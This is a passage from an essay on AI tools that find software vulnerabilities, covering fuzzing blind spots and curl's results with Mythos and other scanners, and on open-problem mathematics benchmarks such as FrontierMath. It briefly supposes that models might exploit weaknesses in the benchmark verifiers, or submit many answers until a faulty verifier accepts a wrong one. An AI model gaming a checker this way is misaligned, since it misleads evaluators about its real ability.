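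A more serious worry is that the same team built both the system and the test, and included only the kind of flaw that Gondar looks for. Jazzer's basic design, by contrast, comes from tools for finding memory errors in C and C++. The gap between 8 and 41 might be smaller in those languages, but models paired with fuzzers have done well there too. Sheng and colleagues' system found 36 of the 40 flaws in the competition's C and C++ programs. It also found at least 29 zero-days in 12 open-source projects, and the maintainers fixed all 29.

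### Three ways for a bug to stay hidden

In the Java experiment, every flaw had a harness that led to it. Many real bugs have none, so *p* in the formula above is zero for them however long the fuzzer runs. The OpenSSL bug that Google found in 2024 with model-written harnesses had been one of these.

In December 2024, when OSS-Fuzz had been running on GStreamer for seven years, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops, had two harnesses covering about 19 percent of its code, while OpenSSL has 139 harnesses, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. The same researcher found a critical flaw in the library that Evince, a document viewer that came with Ubuntu Linux, uses for an older format called DjVu. OSS-Fuzz was testing the library Evince uses for PDF files, but not the one for DjVu.

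*Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, points out that a harness also determines the conditions under which code runs. Google found a bug in cJSON, a library for the JSON data format, by fuzzing a function through a new harness, even though that function already had one.

Some harnesses also stop working. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) describes OSS-Fuzz projects in which some harnesses no longer built while the others kept working, which makes the failure easy to overlook. GitHub mentions projects that failed to build altogether, so OSS-Fuzz wasn't testing them. "Seven years of fuzzing" can therefore include years when nobody fuzzed the code that contained the bug.

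These problems seem to be common. *InsightQL* (2025) examined what held fuzzers back in three popular libraries, including OpenSSL, and traced most of the main obstacles to the harness. More fuzzing time can't remove obstacles caused by the harness. A study that Shirai and colleagues cite attributes 61.7 percent of fuzzing obstacles to the design of the harness.

Other bugs are in code that a fuzzer does reach, but only rarely, because an input has to meet many conditions first. Carlini and colleagues found that existing fuzzers had seldom executed a faulty line in OpenSC, a program for working with smart cards. Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing OpenSC and then analysing the code by hand, without success. It next searched the code for a type of function call that programmers often misuse, found several in a row, and saw that the program might write more text than it had room for.

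A fuzzer might eventually have found the bug in OpenSC, since *p* is tiny but not zero, so the line isn't strictly a blind spot. But when the effort required grows exponentially, finding a bug can take longer than anyone will keep a fuzzer running. The 25 Java flaws that Jazzer never reached are similar, since each had a working harness.

Even code that fuzzers execute all the time can contain a bug that only a particular sequence of operations triggers. CGIF, a library for GIF images, assumed that compressed data always takes less space than the original. But GIF's compression method builds a table of patterns in the data, and in the rare case that the table fills up, the output can be larger than the input and overflow the space set aside for it. Opus 4.6 recognised the problem from the way the method works. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could execute every line of CGIF and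 take every branch and still miss the bug.

Coverage is a poor guide here, according to GitHub. The usual fuzzers record which jumps between blocks of code an input causes, but not their order. Two inputs may cause the same jumps in a different order and leave the program in very different states, yet the fuzzer discards the later one because it causes no new jumps. A bug that depends on one exact value is just as hard to find. In GitHub's example, a fuzzer runs a function 1,910 times without hitting the single value that makes it divide by zero.

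Practical limits keep fuzzers from finding still more bugs. Fuzzers usually allow each input only a few milliseconds to run, and they limit its size. One popular fuzzer sets that limit at a megabyte, but a bug in libxml2 required an input of more than two gigabytes.

### What processor hours measure

Carlini and colleagues cite millions of hours of processor time as evidence that able searchers had failed. But processor hours measure how persistently people applied one method, so they're good evidence only about bugs that method can reach. If one input in a billion triggers a bug, a fuzzer that has run trillions of inputs has almost certainly found it, so any reachable bugs that remain must be triggered by rarer inputs. Processor hours are no evidence about a bug that no harness reaches, and they're much weaker evidence than they seem about bugs like those in OpenSC and CGIF.

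A model that finds such a bug may just have searched differently. In the Java experiment, Gondar triggered 27 flaws with GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, for a total of $182. That is more than three times as many as Jazzer triggered on 50 cores, but it doesn't show that GPT-5-nano is a formidable security researcher, because the model can read code and Jazzer can't.

Beating a fuzzer is too easy a test of a model's skill at finding bugs. A fairer test is to compare the model with people, who also search by reading code. The choice of comparison matters little to the software's users, who are safer once somebody fixes the bug, however the model found it.

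### Had people already read the code?

Supporters of these tests can reply that people had read much of this code too. A human reviewer doesn't need a harness and isn't held up by a checksum. If skilled reviewers studied the faulty lines and missed the bug, it is impressive for an AI to find it, whatever the fuzzers did.

I think this is the right reply in principle, but there is little published evidence for it.

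The February report by Carlini and colleagues cites years of fuzzing but documents no human audit of Ghostscript, OpenSC or CGIF. The claim that thousands of reviewers had missed the old OpenSSL flaws comes from AISLE itself. The reply is more plausible for operating systems and browsers, where Anthropic's April report relies more on human audits.

Even a real audit may not have covered the bug. Reviewers concentrate on the code that looks most exposed. GitHub gives the example of Exiv2, a library that handles metadata in image files. Researchers tend to study how such libraries read files more than how they write them, so bugs in the writing code can last for years. CGIF's bug was also in code that writes files. Audits go out of date too. A reviewer who read FFmpeg's code carefully in 2009, the year before the rewrite, could have found nothing to report.

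An older case shows that software with a reputation for thorough auditing can still contain many bugs. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes two image-processing programs that had already been "widely fuzzed and audited". One researcher had remarked that the trivial bugs were gone. Gaynor and a colleague added the programs to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and February 2018. It began finding security issues in each within hours, and eventually found more than 425. An ordinary fuzzer, with no understanding of the code, had found bugs that the earlier reviewers missed. A tool can therefore outperform human auditors because it uses a different method or more computing power.

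A useful audit record would include the version and files people read and how long they spent on them. If the only recorded search is fuzzing, a model's discovery of a bug shows that it can do something a fuzzer could not. A skilled person can sometimes do that too, as the 29 flaws found in GStreamer show.

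## What does it show when a model finds little? The case of curl

A model may find few flaws in a program because the model is weak, the search was shallow, the program has few flaws left, or earlier searchers already found the easy ones. These explanations are hard to tell apart at the time of the search. For curl, a tool for transferring data, later evidence helps, because people kept searching the program for months after one search found almost nothing, and its developers publish every vulnerability they confirm.

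### What searchers had already done

curl consists of about 176,000 lines of C code and runs on billions of devices. Its founder and lead developer, Stenberg (2016), in *curl security audit*, described thousands of tests running non-stop and a daily automatic scan that had not found a problem in a long time. Yet the audit that Mozilla paid for that year turned up 23 issues. According to Security Affairs, five experts worked on it for 20 days, and nine of the issues were security flaws. A clean daily scan was therefore no proof that the code was free of security flaws.

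By 2026, curl had also been through years of fuzzing and several more audits. AI scanners, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI (Codex Security), then examined the code, and within eight to ten months their reports led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities with their own CVEs.

### May: five claims, one vulnerability

Anthropic offered open-source developers access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Stenberg accepted but never received access, so someone who already had it ran the scan for him. He received the report on 6 May and described it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se.

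The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one of them, at low severity. Three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, flaws than the earlier AI tools, each of which had led to more fixes than Mythos had. He added that the first tools had easier bugs to find, that curl is only one program, and that more flaws certainly remained. He disputed only that Mythos stood out among AI tools, which he considered far better than traditional code scanners.

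In the scan, several copies of the model read source files in parallel, and the main session rechecked each suspected flaw against the code. Nobody used a conventional code scanner alongside the model. The scan found no memory errors, which the report attributed to curl's many built-in safeguards. Stenberg's post doesn't give the cost of the scan or the number of runs.

### What turned up afterwards

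Stenberg's post prompted a lot of research, according to AISLE (2026). By late May, he was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. One of them had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that Codex Security's list was empty. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE then ran its own system and had filed 29 reports by the next day. curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. AISLE had a commercial reason to publicise the result, but the comparison is better evidence than most vendors' claims because Stenberg had announced the empty scans beforehand and curl's own developers judged the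 reports.

In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced on 7 October that the next release would fix 22 flaws, including one of high severity, the first since 2023. A week later the number had grown to 24. AISLE takes credit for 18 of these, but not for the high-severity one. Stenberg explained in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) that Anthropic's Luna Tong found that flaw with the company's new OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. He thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult in practice. Gooding reported in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026) that OSS Scanner uses Mythos and other Claude models.

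| Date in 2026 | Search or release | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Mythos scan | 1 low, from 5 claims |
| 24 June | curl 8.21.0 | 18 (4 medium, 14 low) |
| 24 August | Mythos and Codex Security scans | none |
| 2 September | curl 8.22.0 | 9 (1 medium, 8 low) |
| 14 October | curl 8.23.0 | 24 (1 high) |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 low, from 45 claims |

The September dip occurred at least partly because the exhausted maintainers refused all vulnerability reports during July. Stenberg noted in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November.

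### Were the flaws already there in May?

curl changes quickly. Stenberg's release notes count 531 commits (individual changes to the code) in the June release, and the September release had 525. Some of the flaws that people found in the autumn might therefore not have existed when Mythos scanned the program.

Many of these flaws were already in curl before the scan, according to the project's own records, which list the first version each flaw affects. Version 8.20.0, released on 29 April, a week before the scan, already contained all nine September flaws listed in curl's *CVEs* and at least 12 of the 18 from June. The September flaws date from between 2015 and May 2025. The same version also contained at least nine of October's 24 flaws, including the high-severity one, which dates from February 2025. Another October flaw dates from 2003, according to curl's detailed records.

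Of the 51 vulnerabilities that curl published in the three releases after the scan, at least 30 were in code released before it. The developers may have fixed a few of the June vulnerabilities in the week between that release and the scan. Even so, Mythos found only about one in thirty of the vulnerabilities now known to have been in the code, and that share will shrink if people find more old ones. At least seven of the 30 were memory errors, although the scan had reported none. Three of those seven were in the code for HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, which the report listed among the areas it had covered.

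Years of fuzzing had also covered less than it seemed. Only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Most of the other 67 are logic bugs, such as sending a password to the wrong server, and a fuzzer that watches for crashes misses these.

However, the figure of one in thirty compares a single Mythos scan with hundreds of reports from many people, nearly all of whom also used AI, rather than with any single rival. Later searchers also had hints that the May scan lacked. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that whenever curl publishes a set of vulnerabilities and fixes, an "army" of researchers uses models to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. One published flaw can therefore lead to several more.

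### Forty-five claims, five vulnerabilities

curl enrolled in OSS Scanner's regular service at the end of October. On 5 November the maintainers received an automated email that listed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's initial verdicts on the 45. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all at low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong: the patch it proposed would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

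The scan was therefore right 91 percent of the time (41 of 45) if a correct report is one that finds a real problem, and 11 percent of the time if it must find a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its rate of true positives at 94.2 percent across all the software it has scanned. That figure would be of little use to curl's maintainers unless they knew whether "true" meant a real problem or a vulnerability.

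The maintainers have also gradually become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and they now class more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Stenberg complains that models combine options in strange sequences that nobody is likely to use, then report the result as a security flaw. The team discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but researchers can appeal within the CVE programme, and someone else would then issue the CVE.

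About 43 percent of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80 percent in the November scan. The model's tendency to report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities and the stricter rules both contributed to the increase, but nobody has reclassified the 36 bugs under the May rules to see how much each contributed. The stricter rules can't explain why so many more vulnerabilities were found after the May scan, because they lower the later counts.

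### Why did the May scan find so little?

The later months showed that curl still had many vulnerabilities, though few of them seem to have been serious. Half a year of intense searching turned up one high-severity flaw and none that the project rated critical. The May result was a roughly accurate sign that curl was in little danger, but it badly understated the number of flaws.

Earlier AI tools had certainly found many of the easy bugs. This helps to explain why Mythos led to fewer fixes than they did, and it makes Stenberg's comparison of the totals somewhat unfair to Mythos, as he partly acknowledged. But it doesn't explain why later searchers found so much more, since others had searched the code even more thoroughly by then. AISLE, which had been searching curl since 2025, tried again in August just after Mythos had found nothing, and still found six vulnerabilities.

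It is harder to say whether the model was too weak. Anthropic's scanner found the year's worst flaw in September. That flaw was already in the code during both Mythos scans, which found little or nothing, so finding it was not beyond Claude models in general. But Anthropic had released a newer Mythos in June, and Stenberg does not think Anthropic says exactly which model the scanner uses. The September find may have come from a stronger model, a better scaffold, more runs or Tong's own skill. Stenberg's conclusion that Mythos did no better than its predecessors fairly describes what he received in May, but it is weak evidence of what the model could have done with a different setup.

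A shallow search is the explanation that best fits the May result. In Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD, a single run would very likely have missed the most serious flaw. But too few runs can't be the whole explanation. Mythos had apparently scanned curl more than once by August, when AISLE's system found flaws that Mythos had missed, and more runs help little if they all overlook the same flaws.

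The more likely a search was to find an existing flaw, the more an empty result should lower anyone's estimate of how many flaws remain. Anthropic can measure this likelihood on its 830 OSS-Fuzz entry points, where it knows that a crash exists. Nobody had such a measure for curl in May, but the flaws other people found over the following five months provided a rough one.

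## How do benchmarks built from unsolved mathematics problems work?

An unsolved mathematics problem has one specific goal, which a solver either reaches or doesn't, whereas a search for flaws in a program such as curl has no definite end because nobody knows how many are left. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, has collected unsolved mathematics problems in the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. It released a pilot version with 14 problems early in 2026 and a full version with 50 that July.

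When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* pilot appeared, models had already solved a few open problems, but it was hard to say whether those problems mattered or how seriously anyone had tried them before. According to the pilot's announcement, mathematicians rate each problem before any model solves it, so nobody can decide afterwards that it was unimportant.

### Choosing the problems

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board reviews them. Its members are Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers, according to how much a solution would matter:

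- Moderately interesting: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but isn't a priority for any large research programme.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved a problem like this, but few people outside the subfield would take much interest.
- Major advance: the typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would notice the solution and probably make time to understand its outline.
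- Breakthrough: the typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the solution, which could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

These tiers rank problems by importance, but an important problem can turn out to be easy. To gauge difficulty, Epoch asked the people who proposed the pilot problems how many mathematicians had seriously tried each one. The answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Epoch also asked how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of solving each problem. The guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, and the mathematicians warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

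One pilot problem asks for a polynomial whose symmetries form a particular group called M23. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* estimates that about 100 mathematicians know the problem well but only five to ten have made a serious attempt on it, even though it is in the "major advance" tier. Few of the software searches have such a specific record of earlier attempts.

### How a program checks an answer nobody has

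Many mathematical objects are hard to find but easy to recognise. One problem on the list concerns elliptic curves, which are curves defined by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2*x* + 1. Mathematicians look for points on the curve whose coordinates are both fractions. From a few such points they can often calculate infinitely many others, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points they need to start with. In 2024 two mathematicians raised the record rank to 29. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* requires a solver to submit a curve and 30 points. The verifier checks by calculation that the points lie on the curve, have fractional coordinates and are independent.

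Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, so no program can test every case. The first problem that a model solved was one of these. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with some groups of those points. The task is to use as many points as possible, with each point in at least one group. For any selection of groups, at most *n* points may lie in exactly one selected group. With *n* = 2, for example, three points are possible, with points 1 and 2 in one group and points 2 and 3 in another. Selecting either group alone gives a count of two. Selecting both also gives two, because point 2 lies in both and is not counted.

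Mathematicians already had a recipe that achieves *k*ₙ points, where *k*₁ = 1 and *k*ₙ = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*₍⌊*n*/2⌋₎ + *k*₍⌊(*n*+1)/2⌋₎ (the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down). For *n* = 15 this gives 43 points. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* asks for an algorithm that beats the recipe by a constant factor and already does so at *n* = 15, which requires at least 44 points. For problems of this kind, the verifier runs the algorithm on a selection of numbers too large for a brute-force search. Passing makes it very likely that the algorithm works in general, but doesn't prove it. For this problem, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* later supplied a formal proof of an improved construction.

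Some verifiers gather only numerical evidence. In Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences*, the task is to find a way to show that certain constants, such as ζ(5) = 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + …, are irrational, meaning they aren't fractions of whole numbers. The method for a constant *X* is to find whole numbers *A*ₙ and *B*ₙ for which *B*ₙ − *A*ₙ*X* is never zero but shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *X* were a fraction *p*/*q*, that expression would always be a nonzero whole number divided by *q*, so it could never be closer to zero than 1/*q*. Since it does get closer, *X* is irrational.

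A solver must supply a rule that generates these numbers. The verifier tests the first 650 terms, using the constant's value to 6,000 decimal places. A rule that passes could still fail at a later term, so a mathematician would have to prove that it works for every term.

Epoch tests its verifiers on variants of the problems that have known solutions, but this does not catch every mistake. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. One of them, which had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough, was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself exactly once.

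### What the verifiers leave out

A program can check a claimed counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, but not an ordinary written proof of it. Most problems on the list therefore ask for a concrete object or an algorithm. A large share come from combinatorics and number theory, where people can write down a network or a polynomial exactly and test it by calculation. The benchmark leaves out most statements that something is true of every object of some kind. It also excludes developing new theories, because that has no single answer to check.

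Epoch warned that models might be unusually good at constructions, so progress on this benchmark could overstate their progress in mathematics generally. Models are at least not limited to constructions. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among 372 results (21 percent). That share also depends on the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, so it doesn't show which kind of problem is easier for the model.

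The verifiers also can't confirm that no solution exists, only that one does. Some problems may be impossible as stated, and others may have solutions too large for the program to check. Epoch leaves out problems that mathematicians generally expect to have no solution, but keeps those on which they have no clear view. From very rough guesses about each problem, it estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the 50 problems, or 5 to 20, are unsolvable in this sense, though nobody knows which ones.

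### One use per problem

In the pilot, Epoch gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think through their web apps. The models could generally solve easier "warm-up" versions with known answers, but they made little progress on the real problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and gave up.

Since the July launch, Epoch has given each model four runs per problem. In each run the model can write up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), run programs and search the web. If a verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician confirms it before Epoch adds it to the headline count.

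Once a problem is solved, Epoch retires it, because a later model could look up the published solution or learn it in training. Each problem therefore counts only for whoever solves it first. A new model is tested only on the problems that everyone else has failed to solve, so it could solve none of them and still be stronger than a predecessor that solved three. For this reason, Epoch doesn't publish percentage scores. It reports which problems have been solved and how important they were.

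Models can be compared to some extent just after a problem is first solved. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch gave six other models four runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 solved it twice, and Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking did not solve it. Since newer models from three companies solved the problem, the first success was probably not a fluke, but four runs are too few to rank the three that succeeded.

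Problems that ask for a new record need a special rule, since someone can always try to break the latest one. Epoch counts such a problem as solved when the original record falls. It may still test models against the new record, but unofficially, because few people will have tried to beat it. The elliptic-curve problem shows why this makes sense. The 2024 record of 29 was the first improvement in 18 years. On 20 August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, working with an internal Claude model, posted a curve of rank at least 30, and three days later they posted one of rank at least 31. Getting from 30 to 31 presumably took much less new thinking than getting from 29 to 30.

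### OpenAI's access to the verifiers

Anyone can read the problems, but Epoch charges for access to the verifiers and uses the money to pay mathematicians for more problems. As of September 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers have to tell Epoch and the problem's proposer if a verifier accepts a solution. This condition doesn't cover failed attempts, so OpenAI could fail at a problem many times without outsiders knowing.

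A verifier doesn't contain the answer, so selling access to it doesn't reveal one. OpenAI had a larger potential advantage on the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. It paid for that benchmark and has exclusive access to 290 problems in the first three tiers and to 237 of their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Even so, it's unclear whether this access helped, because GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the shared problems than on the withheld ones in the first three tiers but worse in the fourth.

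OpenAI can use the verifiers to check large numbers of candidate answers immediately, while others have to email theirs to Epoch. OpenAI could also use the results to train a model, and a model that submits many answers has more chances to find a wrong one that a faulty verifier accepts. The advantage is small for the simpler problems, because a competitor can write its own checking program. Anthropic's team broke the elliptic-curve record without buying access.

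### Results by tier

Models have contributed to solutions in all four tiers. The table shows seven of the solved problems.

| Tier | Problem | Whom Epoch credits |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Larger hypergraphs | AI |
| Moderately interesting | Genus 2 curve with a point of prime order 31 or more | Model found a public answer |
| Moderately interesting | Elliptic curve of rank 30 | Humans and AI |
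| Solid result | Description of a group linked to the 2-adic numbers | AI |
| Major advance | Polynomial for the group M23 | Humans (August ruling) |
| Major advance | Election with no fair committee | Humans and AI |
| Breakthrough | Irrationality of ζ(5) | Humans and AI |

The hypergraph solution came first, in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting it from GPT-5.4 Pro. Will Brian, who had proposed the problem, had wondered whether the model's approach might work but thought it looked hard to carry out. Epoch removed the problem in July because it had decided that the problem fell below the minimum for notability, regardless of the solution's quality. Epoch had written that it would be "disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved", and removing a solved problem is hard to reconcile with the promise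 to fix ratings in advance. In Epoch's defence, the proposers had rated their own pilot problems before the editorial board applied a common standard.

The genus 2 problem asks for a more complicated kind of curve with a special point on it. Epoch AI reports in *A Genus 2 Curve over the Rationals with a Rational Torsion Point* that GPT-5.6 Sol found a suitable curve by searching the web. The curve was in a public database maintained by two mathematicians, but nobody had checked whether it had the required property. The model's success is therefore evidence of skill at searching and recognising a solution, rather than of new mathematics. Epoch had warned in advance that overlooked prior work would make a solution less impressive, and it has since moved the target from 31 to 37.

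In the second tier, Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q_2* asks for an explicit description of a group that encodes information about extensions of the 2-adic numbers, a number system based on divisibility by two. On 9 June, David Roe, who had proposed the problem, got an answer from Claude Fable 5 that the verifier accepted. Two weeks later, David Turturean got an accepted answer from GPT-5.5 Pro. Neither answer came with a full proof at that point. Roe and Turturean worked on a proof with GPT-5.5 Pro and later published a write-up of the solution.

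For two of the higher-tier problems, the solvers didn't produce what the verifier was built to check. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* concerns elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. A committee is fair unless some group of voters would all prefer another set of candidates, no larger than their share of the electorate entitles them to. The task is to find an election in which no committee is fair, but Becker, Greger and Peters proved that none exists. They credit the main idea to GPT-6 Astra. Peters doubted that the team would have found the proof without the model, but also thought the model couldn't have solved the problem from a simple prompt.

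The proof that ζ(5) is irrational, which mathematicians have formalised in Lean, also takes a different route from the one Epoch asked for. OpenAI's October release then settled the question for Catalan's constant, another constant on the same problem's list. Epoch reasonably counts both problems as solved, but its automatic checks contributed nothing to either verdict.

Epoch's rules on credit also changed during the year. On 11 August it classed the M23 problem as solved by humans, because one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. An Anthropic researcher had credited the find to three people and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*,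 notes that the team also found matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2,000. In September Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for results in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It suggests treating these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A count of "AI solutions" therefore depends on when Epoch made its rulings and how the reader classifies results with shared credit.

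According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), one purpose of the benchmark is to supply a "denominator" for AI's successes, a fixed list of problems to count them against. The number of attempts is not fixed. Of the seven solutions in the table, only the genus 2 curve was first found in Epoch's own runs. Outside groups found the other six first, using different amounts of computing and human help. In June, Epoch stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website.

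### Other collections of open problems

Epoch's newer benchmark controls more of the test conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

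The model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Unlike the custom verifiers, this method can handle general statements, and it works even if the conjecture is false. One of the conjectures concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ. Its proof doesn't establish how large the set has to be, so a custom verifier would have had no specific set to test.

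Formalising a proof in Lean can take a lot of work, which is partly why Epoch avoided Lean in the earlier benchmark. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI proof on the unit distance problem that took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model may therefore find a correct argument but fail the test because it can't formalise it.

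In the first official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures within the budget, and four other models settled none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved the conjecture on the sums of sets in that run, but Epoch didn't count this because the attempt cost $405, which was over the budget. The attempt could exceed the budget because Epoch had metered GPT-6 Astra at a cheaper model's prices. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often on larger budgets, settled two more conjectures, bringing the total to five. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

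According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and models had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release. Epoch keeps the solved problems in the set and reports percentages. If a new model's training data extends past the date of a solution, Epoch can leave that problem out and compare all models on the rest. This works as long as enough unsolved problems remain.

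Adamczewski and Bloom compare several other collections. HorizonMath has 101 problems, some of which ask for an exact formula for a number. It accepts a formula that matches the number to high precision, and uses a language model to reject answers that merely write the number out. OEIS Open takes 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences and checks proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain, and some may have had very little attention.

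First Proof uses problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. Because every problem has a solution, testers can learn more from a failure than they could on an open problem, which may have none. However, the grading takes far more work. In the second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 written proofs from four AI systems, and at least one system passed on 7 of the 10 problems.

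UQ, which researchers at Stanford released in 2025, covers more than mathematics. It consists of unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Instead of verifiers like Epoch's, it uses language models to screen proposed answers, and people then judge the ones that pass. This allows UQ to include questions whose answers no program could check, but a screening model can accept a plausible mistake. An unanswered question on a website is also weaker evidence of difficulty than a problem that two teams of mathematicians have worked on, because the right person may never have seen it.

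### What the editors expected

In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik calls the problems' open status a "strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. He expected at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but thought any breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and consist mostly of counterexamples or rare objects. The result on ζ(5) confirms the first prediction. The second already looks too cautious, because few of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples.

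Litt was more cautious about what a solution would show. He thought some answers might already be implicit in the literature, as the genus 2 curve turned out to be, and that models might exploit weaknesses in the verifiers. He also expected a burst of easier solutions, then a lull.

Bloom wanted readers to study the models' methods as well as their scores. When he wrote, AI had made progress by combining existing ideas, often in surprising ways, and he wanted to know whether it could invent new techniques. He argued that models that solved every problem on the list would have reached the frontier of research in many areas, but only for "a certain type of question". Research also involves deciding what to ask, which these benchmarks leave to people. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt's remark that finding the right statement of a crucial lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, is often much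 harder than proving it.

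## What did the AI proofs of famous conjectures show?

Most of the problems in these benchmarks are little known outside their fields. In 2026, AI models also helped settle or advance four questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades or longer: the unit distance problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem.

### The unit distance problem

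In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a well-chosen square grid gives somewhat more. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number can't exceed a fixed multiple of *n*^(4/3), and nobody lowered that exponent in the next four decades. For a million points, this left the maximum somewhere between a few million pairs and roughly a hundred million.

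By July 2026 AI had made enough progress on the problem for Epoch AI to cite it as an example of a significant, autonomous contribution to research mathematics. The proof relies on a deep theorem that people had already proved, which is mainly why it was so laborious to formalise in Lean. More generally, Epoch thought that even AI's most impressive results had so far "consisted of applying known techniques", and that it would be a significant step forward if AI developed new theory to solve a problem. The other three results came after Epoch wrote this.

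### Navier–Stokes: a race in September, a stronger result in November

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Engineers and weather forecasters solve them approximately on computers, but nobody knew whether the exact equations always have sensible solutions. According to the equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly might reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Under the official statement, proving a blowup in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force would also solve the problem.

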